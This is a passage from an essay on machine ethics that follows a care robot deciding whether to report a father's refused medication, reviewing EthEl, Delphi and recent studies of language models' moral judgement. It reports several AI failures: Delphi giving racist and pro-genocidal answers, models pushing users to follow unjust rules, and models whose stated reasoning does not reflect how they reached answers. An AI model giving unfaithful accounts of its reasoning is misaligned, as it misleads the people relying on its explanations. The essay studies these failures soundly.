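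Anderson and Anderson believe that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in the experts' judgements. They used it in two systems. MedEthEx asks a doctor questions about a case, turns the answers into scores and recommends either accepting the patient's refusal or trying again to change the patient's mind. EthEl, a system for elder care, decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to notify an overseer, usually a doctor.

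### Scoring the father's refusal

EthEl does almost the same job as the care robot, so the father's case is a good test of the principle. Suppose his daughter is the overseer, since the family agreed that the robot would call her if he was in danger. Calling her takes the place of trying again.

The father understands what the tablet is for and what may happen without it, so keeping quiet scores +2 for autonomy. Missing two doses would do him a little harm and lose him a little benefit, so keeping quiet scores −1 for each of the other two duties. Calling his daughter scores −1 for autonomy and +1 for each of the others. These are the same scores as in the antibiotic case, so the robot should again keep quiet.

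By the eighth day, his life is in serious danger. Keeping quiet now scores −2 for both harm and benefit, and calling scores +2 for both. But if his mind is still clear, his decision is fully autonomous, and under the principle the robot should still keep quiet. Some people would agree, because competent adults may refuse treatment even when it would save their lives. The daughter could object that the principle takes no account of agreements, and the family had one about danger.

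The scores are also open to dispute. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient is sufficiently free from pressure by others and from internal constraints such as discomfort, the effects of medication and irrational fears. The tablet makes the father dizzy, and he is afraid of falling and perhaps of being sent back to the nursing home, so someone could reasonably conclude that his decision isn't fully autonomous. And since a few missed doses do "little" harm, today's harm could be scored as −1 or 0.

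| Is his decision fully autonomous? | Do two missed doses count as harm? | Today | Eighth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Keep quiet | Keep quiet |
| No | Yes | Call | Call |
| No | No | Keep quiet | Call |

The last row is the only one in which the robot waits and then calls, which is probably what most people would want. To get that result, it has to treat a clear-headed man's decision as less than fully autonomous.

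EthEl scores harm more gradually. The overseer enters the greatest harm that missing the medication could do and how many hours that would take, and the harm score grows over time. If the harm to the father rises steadily from 0 to 2 over a week, it reaches 1 after three and a half days. A robot that counted a violation only once the score reached 1 would call his daughter then, but again only if it hadn't classified his decision as fully autonomous.

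So most of the moral judgement happens during the scoring. Once somebody has decided how free the father's choice is and what counts as harm, applying the principle is trivial. A language model could probably suggest scores from a description of the case, but it would be making the difficult judgement before the learned principle was applied.

### Whether the teachers can be wrong

Anderson and Anderson took their method from John Rawls. In 1951, he proposed generalising from people's intuitive judgements about cases, testing the generalisations on further cases, and repeating this until the principle and the judgements agreed. Rawls later let principles correct the judgements too, which made the method full reflective equilibrium.

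Someone who dislikes the verdict on the eighth day could therefore change the principle, perhaps by adding an exception when a life is at risk, or decide that the principle is right and that she had underestimated the father's right to refuse. Inductive logic programming can only change the principle, because its rule has to fit all the training cases. If Buchanan and Brock had misjudged one of the four cases, the program would have learned their mistake and applied it to other patients.

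The method gives its designers a good way to find duties they left out. If two cases have identical scores but ethicists recommend different actions, then either the scale is too coarse or something relevant is missing. The antibiotic patient and the father currently have identical scores. If ethicists thought the robot should call the daughter anyway, Anderson and Anderson would look for a difference between the cases, and they would soon find the family's agreement. They could then add a duty to keep agreements.

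Each new duty multiplies the number of possible cases, though. Adding a duty to keep agreements and a duty of honesty, each with three levels, would raise the number from 18 to 162. The program also can't discover a missing duty on its own, because ethicists must first disagree with its verdict.

The father's case also shows how a principle can go wrong when it is applied in a new setting. The program learned from doctors who were deciding whether to talk to a patient again, which doesn't reveal the patient's business to anyone else. Treating the robot's notifying the daughter as equivalent ignores that it reveals a secret and may prompt her to bring up the nursing home.

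One objection is that ethicists often disagree, which would leave the program with nothing to learn from. Anderson and Anderson reply that ethicists do agree about many things, such as the wrongness of slavery, and that few of them think every answer is as good as any other. They also argue that breaking a dispute down into duties and scores may resolve it, or at least show exactly where the two sides differ. Where there is no consensus, they think machines probably shouldn't act at all.

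The second reply is persuasive. Two people who disagree about the father could discover that they differ only over whether his fear makes his choice less free. The third reply works for some machines, such as a weapon that nobody has to switch on, but not for the care robot, which can't avoid the dispute by doing nothing because keeping quiet is one of the disputed options.

Susan Leigh Anderson later made an exception to the rule about consensus. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), she says that she and Michael Anderson used to oppose letting machines act autonomously where lives were at stake, because such decisions were too controversial. She changed her mind about driverless cars because she expected them to kill fewer people than human drivers do. She thought the public might accept them if the majority in each society decided how the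 cars should behave in a fatal emergency.

### Learning from the crowd

*Top-down* design gives a machine moral rules in advance, while *bottom-up* design has it learn from examples. EthEl combines the two, since people chose the duties and the program learned how to settle conflicts between them. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, was much more bottom-up. It had no list of duties and learned from the public instead of ethicists.

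Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give two reasons for teaching a machine from people's judgements rather than written rules. The first is that machines had trouble applying abstract rules to real situations, especially when rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. The second is that researchers who write the rules put more of their own values into the machine than researchers who collect other people's judgements.

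Delphi's developers started with a language model that Google had trained on ordinary text, using a version with extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Paid online workers in the United States, most of them white and educated, made the judgements. Delphi replied to a short description of a situation with a phrase such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

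Delphi could often take account of added details. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On Norm Bank examples it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the workers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. Delphi had an advantage because its training examples came from the same collection as the test.

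People who tried the public version of Delphi soon found bad answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it approved of spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and called only $15 billion wasteful. Visitors could also get it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website had a disclaimer. Its creators acknowledged that it also had trouble with illegal acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their example of running a red light, which being in a hurry should never excuse, though an emergency makes the case harder.

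Jiang and colleagues measured some of these failures. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly rejected 1.3% of them. It did worst on statements about groups defined by wealth or class, wrongly rejecting about 6% of them. When the statements said that people *should* have each right, the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Part of the problem may be that Delphi had learned how the world treats poor people along with how people think it should treat them.

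It also had limited knowledge of other cultures. For example, it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where people regard the practice as unclean.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better accuracy would not solve the basic problem. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone can check an ox's weight, but an average of moral opinions may just reflect a common prejudice. Their example is discrimination against Roma people, which most of the population supports in some parts of Europe. Errors in guessing a weight largely cancel out because some people guess too high and others too low, whereas a shared prejudice pushes opinions in the same direction.

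Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to predict people's judgements, not to state moral truths. Talat and colleagues reply that a system which answers "it's wrong" is telling people what to do, whatever its designers intended. Opinion pollsters regularly predict moral opinions without endorsing them, so the reply goes too far if it means that nobody can. But it does apply to a care robot that acts on the prediction. If the robot kept quiet because most workers would say "it's okay", it would be treating the majority's opinion as the correct verdict.

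Talat and colleagues also object to the form of the data. Most of the situations were short snippets, many from Reddit, and some of the judgements weren't moral ones. For example, Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible health advice. A snippet would be particularly unhelpful in the father's case, because the robot would have to pick one of several true descriptions of his morning before asking for a verdict.

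### Using rules to correct the crowd

A *hybrid* design combines learning from examples with rules or principles that can correct what the machine has learned. Jiang and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, they collected questions that the public demo had got wrong, many about race and other social justice issues, and paid people to judge them. Training on these examples reduced errors on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. The new judgements still came from a crowd, but the researchers chose which gaps to fill.

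The second version added explicit reasoning. To judge "shooting a bear to save your child", the system did the following:

1. It split the description into parts, such as shooting a bear and saving your child, and wrote paraphrases of the whole.
2. It collected Delphi's judgement of each part and each paraphrase.
3. It added judgements from ten general moral rules, including one against killing.
4. It marked which judgements supported or contradicted each other.
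5. It looked for the final answer that left the fewest contradictions.

The system classified shooting the bear as morally neutral. Its approach is closer to reflective equilibrium than the inductive method is, because it can reject a judgement about a case on the basis of a rule, and can reject a rule when a set of judgements outweighs it. Another advantage is that people can inspect the steps and see which judgement the system discarded.

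But picking the verdict with the fewest contradictions is itself a way of combining considerations, and someone has to choose that method. If four judgements favour the father's privacy and a fifth is that he may die, the fifth may matter more than the other four. Designers can give it a larger weight, but then they have to decide how much larger.

### What the machine takes the words to mean

Even a machine with the right principles has to interpret the words in them. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues that every way of doing so has a serious problem. The family's agreement that the robot would call the daughter if her father was "in danger" illustrates his point.

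The designers could give "danger" a strict definition, such as seven missed tablets in a row. The robot would then do nothing if the father took a tablet every Sunday and skipped the other six days. The designers could add exceptions, but Arvan doubts that people could ever agree on a complete list.

They could instead let the robot interpret the word itself. It might then decide that a lonely old man is always in danger, and ring his daughter every hour. Arvan's example comes from the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer instructed to protect humans concludes that it must enslave them for their own good.

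Arvan expects that if the robot instead learned the meaning from how people behave, it would lie, bully and break confidences as they do, possibly more effectively. He cites a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from its users in less than a day.

Arvan tests the argument on GenEth, a later system by the Andersons that works out principles through a dialogue with ethicists. One of its principles, for cars that can take control from the driver, covered such things as staying in lane, avoiding collisions and preventing imminent harm. Five ethicists answered 24 questions, and 88% of their answers matched GenEth's. Arvan objects that a percentage doesn't show how bad the mistakes are, and that a machine that is right 99% of the time is unacceptable if the other 1% is horrendous. The same objection applies to Delphi's 92.8%.

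Arvan also imagines two families, old friends, driving side by side. A distracted driver behind them is about to cause a pile-up that could kill six people. One family's car could prevent it by swerving into the other family's car, which would kill three children. Arvan thinks GenEth would almost certainly swerve, because its principle gives no weight to friendship or to the distracted driver's negligence. He didn't run the case, and GenEth's scores are so coarse that it is hard to be sure. But he is clearly right that the principle leaves out things many people consider important.

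The third part of his argument seems weaker now than it did in 2018. A machine that copies what people do will copy their lies, but it can also learn what "lie" means from the same people, since even liars complain about being lied to. Language models learn from an enormous amount of such talk. But Delphi learned from people's judgements rather than their conduct and still picked up their prejudices, which suggests that the worry remains.

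Arvan proposes building machines that imagine possible futures, as people do when they worry about regretting a decision, and that keep track of the meanings people negotiate with one another. On this view, the robot should ask the father and daughter what they meant by "danger." That is a good question, but asking it this morning might make the daughter suspicious.

Anderson and colleagues don't discuss Arvan, but the interview contains part of a reply. Susan Leigh Anderson expects machines to work in particular settings, each with a limited number of relevant features, so nobody needs a definition of harm that works everywhere. Principles can also change as new problems come up. Michael Anderson adds that people also have finite minds, make mistakes and learn from them. He was sceptical that deep learning, the method behind language models, had much to offer, because he thought there was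 too little data about ethics and no way to guarantee good behaviour. Language models have since progressed enough that the first reason no longer holds, though the second still does.

The appeal to limited settings works well for the car that swerves, since engineers can restrict what a car may do. It is less convincing for the care robot. The robot deals with one patient and one tablet in one house, yet the verdict may depend on a promise, an old quarrel and what the daughter would do with the news. Its designers could avoid much of this by having the robot announce, at the first refusal, that it will call the doctor after the fourth. Many people would accept that arrangement, but the designers would have weighed the father's privacy against his safety themselves, leaving the robot only to count refusals.

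## How well current language models judge moral cases

The robot's designers could describe the father's refusal to a general language model and ask it what to do, instead of scoring duties. Unlike Delphi, the model would need no special training on moral examples, and its answer would probably read well. Researchers disagree about how much merit such answers have beyond that.

### What readers think of the answers

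*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early blind comparison. Alan Turing had suggested testing a machine by whether people could tell its written replies from a person's. Colin Allen and colleagues later proposed a moral version, but a machine could fail it by giving noticeably better answers than people do. They therefore added a comparative version, which a machine passes if judges find its answers at least as moral as a person's.

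Aharoni and colleagues used ten short scenarios, half describing moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half describing breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 and 68 students on an introductory philosophy course explained why each act was or wasn't wrong. For each scenario, the researchers kept the best student answer and GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared the two without knowing that a machine had written one of them.

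The participants preferred GPT-4 to the student on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and agreement with the answer. There was no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4's lead was moderate. Over the ten scenarios, the average participant picked it as the more intelligent writer about three more times than they picked the student, and as the more virtuous about one more time.

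When participants learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them identified it more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative version of the test but failed the original. Most participants mentioned word choice and length as clues, and GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324 for the human answers.

The same clues may have raised the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the experiment, attributes the high ratings to style. The scenarios were also easy. Almost everyone already agrees that armed robbery is wrong, for example, so participants were mostly comparing how well two writers explained a verdict they already held.

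*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such findings, given how difficult the column's questions are.

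These ratings are good evidence that readers find the models' advice sensible, but weaker evidence that it is correct. A reader who disagrees with Appiah will probably rate his advice lower, even if Appiah noticed something the reader missed.

Ordinary people are supposed to be able to follow moral reasons, so their opinion of an argument counts for more in ethics than in particle physics. It would be surprising if 900 people consistently preferred advice that was badly wrong given the facts they had.

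In the care robot's case, a model could write equally persuasive paragraphs for calling the daughter and for keeping quiet, and whichever one the family read might convince them. Aharoni and colleagues worried that people would accept harmful guidance uncritically for this sort of reason. Their own participants preferred a chatbot's answers to a person's, but said they were fairly unwilling to ask one for moral advice.

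### Marking models against philosophers

One way to look past an answer's style is to check which considerations it contains. For *MoReBench*, philosophers wrote scoring rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted by importance, such as whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, and avoids harmful advice. The model being tested writes a moral analysis of the case, and another model marks each criterion as met or not.

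Leading models scored only about 60–75%, which looked like evidence that they still reason poorly about morality. Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar disputed this in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026). The philosophers had listed everything a good answer might mention, but the models had written ordinary answers, and even good answers leave things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to do what the philosophers had done and write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. They then checked how much of the philosophers' content the models' rubrics contained.

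| Model | Philosophers' content in the model's rubric | Score for the model's ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three models were among the best available at release. The other four are small enough to run on a good laptop, yet two of them captured more of the philosophers' content than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

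That could mean that language models easily learn which considerations bear on a dilemma, because people discuss them so often in the models' training text. Zhu and Lazar interpret the result this way. It could also mean that the measure is too easy to score well on. Some sensible criteria, such as considering everyone the decision affects, apply to almost any dilemma, so a model that produced the same thirty criteria every time might score well without understanding the case.

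A useful check would be to score each model's rubric against the philosophers' rubric for an unrelated dilemma. If criteria written for the father's refusal also captured most of what matters in a case about, say, a dishonest accountant, high capture scores would show little. Without this check, 89% is weak evidence that a model has understood a particular case, and the comparison with small models makes it weaker.

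The two groups differ much more in their ordinary answers, where the larger models seem better at selecting considerations and organising them into an analysis. This is closer to what the robot has to do, because the family has little time and doesn't need a list of thirty considerations.

Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the philosophers or only the models had raised. They used 11 models and 100 dilemmas, picking dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have made unusually many points that the models lacked. Even so, the models' rubrics contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' lacked, compared with 2,542 the other way round, and the kinds of points differed too.

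| What the point concerns | Only the philosophers | Only the models |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or how to frame the problem | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| The obligations and limits of a role | 176 | 173 |

Much of the models' lead comes from advice about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma fairly. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of this may not count as a moral consideration. The philosophers more often raised consequences specific to the case, including effects on relationships and trust. In the father's case, these would include how a phone call might reopen the quarrel about the nursing home. But the models made more points about deception and respect for dignity, so some of their extra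 material is substantive. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique, and its own rubrics had the largest lead over the philosophers', which is a reason for some caution about the exact numbers.

Finally, they argue that the philosophers' rubrics were too strict. *MoReBench* had told the philosophers to use criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the 11,450 criteria broke this rule and rewrote those, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

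Whether the new scores are fairer depends on what the rewriting removed from the criteria. Suppose a criterion for the father's case required an answer to say that a call might lead the daughter to suggest the nursing home again. A more general version might require only that the answer consider how she would react. That would be fairer to a well-argued answer that relied on other considerations, but it would also give credit to an answer that never mentioned the nursing home. On the rewritten criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, so the easier exam hardly distinguished between them.

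Zhu and Lazar concede that nobody has scored philosophers' ordinary answers in the same way, so a score of 60% could be worse than a person's, equal to it or better. They also say that the rubrics do not test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations. Their reanalysis shows that the original scores were poor evidence of incompetence, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could reach the right verdict about the tablet.

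Lazar argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and he recommends giving one of the best models a personal dilemma to see this. He used to regard machine ethics as mostly a waste of time because the systems couldn't perceive a situation well enough to judge it, but he says they have changed enormously since 2022. His assessment seems right for written cases.

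But his own group has found that models are far too inclined to make users follow rules, even unjust or absurd ones. A care robot with this tendency might treat the family's agreement as binding in circumstances none of them had considered.

Other results fit his optimism less well. Zhu and Lazar cite Rezaei and colleagues (2025), who tested whether models could recognise appropriate behaviour in first-person videos. The best models did far worse than humans. This matters more for the father than for someone typing a question into a chatbot, because a robot in a kitchen has to work from what it sees and hears.

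Grizzard and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT's moral judgements agreed only weakly with people's once they looked beyond correlation. Suppose people rate the wrongness of three acts as 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, and a model rates them as 5, 7 and 9. The correlation is perfect, but the model rates every act three points worse. A robot that judged this way would rank the family's options correctly but might still conclude that all of them were unacceptable.

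### The same case in different words

A model that judges a case on its facts should give the same verdict however the question is presented. Oh and Demberg (2025) tested this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* by having models choose between pairs of driverless-car crashes from the Moral Machine experiment. They changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", swapped the order of the crashes, and altered the punctuation and wording of the instructions.

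| Model | Answers that changed with the new labels | Answers that changed when the crashes swapped places | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 12.6% |

A model choosing at random would have changed about half its answers. Mistral changed more than half when the crashes swapped places, because it tended to pick the same position regardless of which crash was there.

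An earlier researcher concluded from similar questions that Llama 2 preferred to save men, physically fit people and the old. Oh and Demberg traced this result to the way he had generated the scenarios, which more often put those groups on the side the model tended to choose anyway. In balanced scenarios, some models showed hardly any preferences.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. The largest was much more stable than the rest, especially about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. The models answered accurately across the different versions when the choice was simply between killing people and sparing them, so they could follow the instructions. Their answers became unreliable when the considerations conflicted.

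In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B on 2,939 everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. The researchers then changed the story or the way they asked for a verdict.

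| What changed | Average share of verdicts that changed | Most stable model | Least stable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% | 3.9% | 13.4% |
| An irrelevant detail or sentence | 7.5% | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| A sentence meant to win or lose sympathy | 10.8% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| The point of view, with the forum's slang removed | 24.3% | 17.2% | 30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% | 13.0% | 30.0% |
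| The same instructions in another part of the prompt | 22.5% | 11.0% | 39.0% |
| The story alone, with no instructions | 55.0% | 47.0% | 69.0% |

Irrelevant details changed the models' verdicts no more than asking again did. Retelling the story from another point of view had a much larger effect. A change in point of view may sometimes justify a different verdict, because people who tell their own story often leave out what doesn't suit them. But moving identical instructions to another part of the prompt changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, even though it added no information about the dispute.

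The figure in the last row is probably too high, because another model had to sort free-form advice into the five categories, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66% of the time. Even so, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when asked for a verdict first, but in 9.2% when given only the story, to which they mostly responded with support and practical advice. A father who told a chatbot about his morning might therefore be told that his worries were understandable, while a robot that asked the same model for a verdict might be told that he was treating his daughter badly.

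One dispute in the study resembles the father's. Caffeine gives a man's girlfriend severe anxiety, and when she asks him for tea, he questions whether she really wants it, which makes her feel judged. Three of the four models first said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Whether he was right to question her about the tea doesn't depend on what he wrote afterwards, though a human reader might also like him less for writing it.

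Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable. They changed 54% of the time when the researchers altered the story, compared with 9% for verdicts that the other person was at fault. The father and daughter both have reasonable complaints, so verdicts on their case are probably unstable too.

Four models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers changed how they asked. The models often stopped to check their conclusions, but mostly in cases where their verdicts were unstable anyway. Checking may still have helped a little, since difficult cases prompt it.

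van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test people on the altered stories, so nobody can conclude from their figures that people would be steadier. People's judgements also vary with how a case is set up. *A moral Turing test* describes the familiar finding that people are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they must push the person themselves, and reports that two GPT-3.5 models showed the same effect. Many philosophers think that pushing someone is morally different, however, and nobody thinks that about "(A)" and "(B)".

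Zhu and Lazar mention two other studies that suggest the models' moral judgements are fragile. Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. If the father mentioned that a friend had died, for example, the robot shouldn't be more likely to ring his daughter about the tablet, unless grief was part of why he refused it. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that models' moral decisions show amplified cognitive biases. If so, copying human judgement can make its faults worse.

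The optimistic and pessimistic results come partly from different generations of models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested models released in 2024 and 2025, while Zhu and Lazar included some from early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Newer models may well be more consistent, but a high score for listing considerations wouldn't show that, because a model can list everything that matters in a case and still give a verdict that depends on the order of the instructions.

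Designers can measure the instability before it does any harm. van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models about the same dispute 15 times and calculated how spread out the verdicts were:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible verdicts and $p_k$ is the share of answers giving verdict $k$. The result is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers split evenly among all the verdicts. Suppose the robot has five options and generates 15 answers about what to do. If 12 are to keep quiet and 3 are to call the doctor, the result is about 0.31. In the study, verdicts with a value near 0.05 had roughly a 15–25% chance of changing when the story changed, and those near 0.4 had a 35–55% chance.

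A robot could therefore ask a person for help when the value is high. That wouldn't catch every problem, because a model can also be consistently wrong. In the father's case, asking for help could also mean telling someone his secret.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model usually gives reasons for its verdict, and it would be easier to trust if those reasons had produced the verdict. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that the reasons often don't produce it. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, which sorts moral reasoning into six stages. People at the lowest stages think about punishment and their own interests, those at the middle stages about rules and what others expect, and those at the highest about abstract principles such as rights.

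The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, each with three kinds of prompt, and had other models classify the answers by stage of moral reasoning. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to save his dying wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. Of more than 600 answers, 86% belonged to the two highest stages. About 20% of people's answers belong to those stages, and about half belong to the fourth stage, which is concerned with law and order.

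The models' answers also stayed at nearly the same stage across every dilemma, whereas people's stage tends to vary with the problem. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged above stage five. Kasat and colleagues infer that models learn in training to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

Those results fit other explanations. A person who appeals to rights in every dilemma may just believe in rights, and two answers at the same stage can contain very different judgments about the cases. A machine also need not learn morality in the order that children do. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that developers train models to talk about rights and avoiding harm, the same language that places answers in Kohlberg's highest stages. High scores may therefore reflect what the scale counts as mature.

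More worryingly, the researchers found that some models' reasons did not match their choices. Reasons and choices were fairly consistent overall, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often gave principled reasons for choices that the researchers classified at a lower stage. This mismatch was least common in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen model, both trained to reason at length.

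This measure is flawed because Kohlberg's stages describe how someone argues, and people at any stage can argue for either choice. Heinz might refuse to steal because he is afraid of prison or because he thinks everybody's property deserves equal respect. So a choice alone doesn't reveal someone's stage, and a mismatch between choice and stage isn't necessarily a contradiction.

A robot would contradict itself more plainly if it said the father's wishes should decide the matter and then called his daughter anyway. Kasat and colleagues suggest looking for contradictions more directly, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding principle supports the wrong action. A model that mostly follows the rhetoric should then make predictable mistakes.

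Better evidence that stated reasons can mislead comes from outside ethics. Kasat and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 regularly wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. People also invent reasons afterwards, and their verdicts may still be sound. But the robot's family couldn't rely on its explanation to predict what it would do next time.

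Researchers can also look inside the model. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models from four families. To find a model's representation of loyalty, for example, they recorded its internal activity as it read scenarios about loyalty and as it read other scenarios, and subtracted one average from the other:

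$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{loyalty}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{other}})$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers describing the activity at one layer of the model, and $v$ is the direction in which loyalty scenarios shift it. They checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. They then added a multiple of $v$, scaled to a standard length, to the model's activity while it was working on a new case:

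$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Changing $\alpha$ shifted the models' answers in the expected direction. The concepts were already present after the initial training on ordinary text, before developers trained the models to be helpful assistants.

This counts against the idea that models merely attach moral words to verdicts they reach in some other way. If the loyalty direction had no connection to the verdict, adding more of it should make no systematic difference. But the experiment doesn't show that loyalty influences the verdict in the right way. A robot could have a clear concept of loyalty and still side with the daughter because she pays for the robot.

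### Tests that are harder to pass by imitation

In their roadmap, Haas and colleagues describe one reason it is hard to establish that a model is morally competent, which they call the *facsimile problem*. A model may reproduce the form of good moral reasoning because it has read a great deal of it, so an acceptable answer to a familiar question doesn't show whether the model could have worked it out. Philosophers have discussed the trolley problem and Heinz's drug for decades, for example, so models have read both the questions and the commentary.

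They therefore propose new cases in which the familiar answer would be wrong. One of their examples, mentioned in UAB Reporter, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. That could happen if a man donated sperm so that his infertile son could have a child, since the son and the child would then have the same biological father. The case sounds like incest, so a model that relied on resemblance to familiar cases might condemn it. A competent model could still object, for instance because the arrangement might confuse the child, but it shouldn't treat the case as incest, because no relatives had sex.

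A defender of the models can argue that a model is responding to morally relevant considerations if it gives good answers to new cases, changes them when a relevant fact changes, and keeps them when only irrelevant facts change. On this view, that is all moral competence requires in the weaker sense, even if the model acquired it by imitation. People also learn to reason about morality partly by imitating others.

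This reply seems right about the definition, but in practice testers can try only a limited number of cases, and a model may have learned a shortcut that works in all of them. Looking inside the model might reveal such a shortcut, although methods like those of Yu and colleagues can't yet trace a whole moral argument. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* mentions another approach, by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), which evaluates whether a model's justification holds up under scrutiny. That would work well for detecting weak imitations, but less well for a model that was very good at defending whatever it had said.

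A second difficulty is that many moral and non-moral considerations interact, which Haas and colleagues call *moral multidimensionality*. They want testers to change the details of a case, as in the surprise-party example, and also to repeat the questions in different wordings and formats. In one experiment they cite, models gave opposite answers to the same question when researchers asked for a short open answer instead of a multiple-choice one.

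A detail may matter only in combination with another, so testers need some care in choosing which to change. The daughter's visit on Saturday gives the father little reason to wait unless he means to tell her then. A tester who changed only the date of the visit might wrongly conclude that a competent model was ignoring something important. The tester therefore needs a moral view about which combinations matter before starting the test.

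Joshua May, who helped write the roadmap, doesn't believe current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He and Lazar disagree less than it may seem. Lazar's strongest claims are about recognising and understanding moral reasons, which he distinguishes from being disposed to act on them. May mainly objects to talk of models' "moral expertise" when nobody has suitable tests for it. A model could do very well on Zhu and Lazar's rubrics and still fail when someone reworded the case.

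The last difficulty is *moral pluralism*, which better test cases won't remove. Standards differ between cultures and between areas of life, so what counts as a good answer may depend on where the people in the case live.

Haas and colleagues suggest a worldwide effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Stanford's *Moral evaluations*, a page of class notes, includes a student's question about how to define a culturally acceptable range of answers and what to do when people disagree about it. A test designed for one country would still have to account for disagreement among families there.

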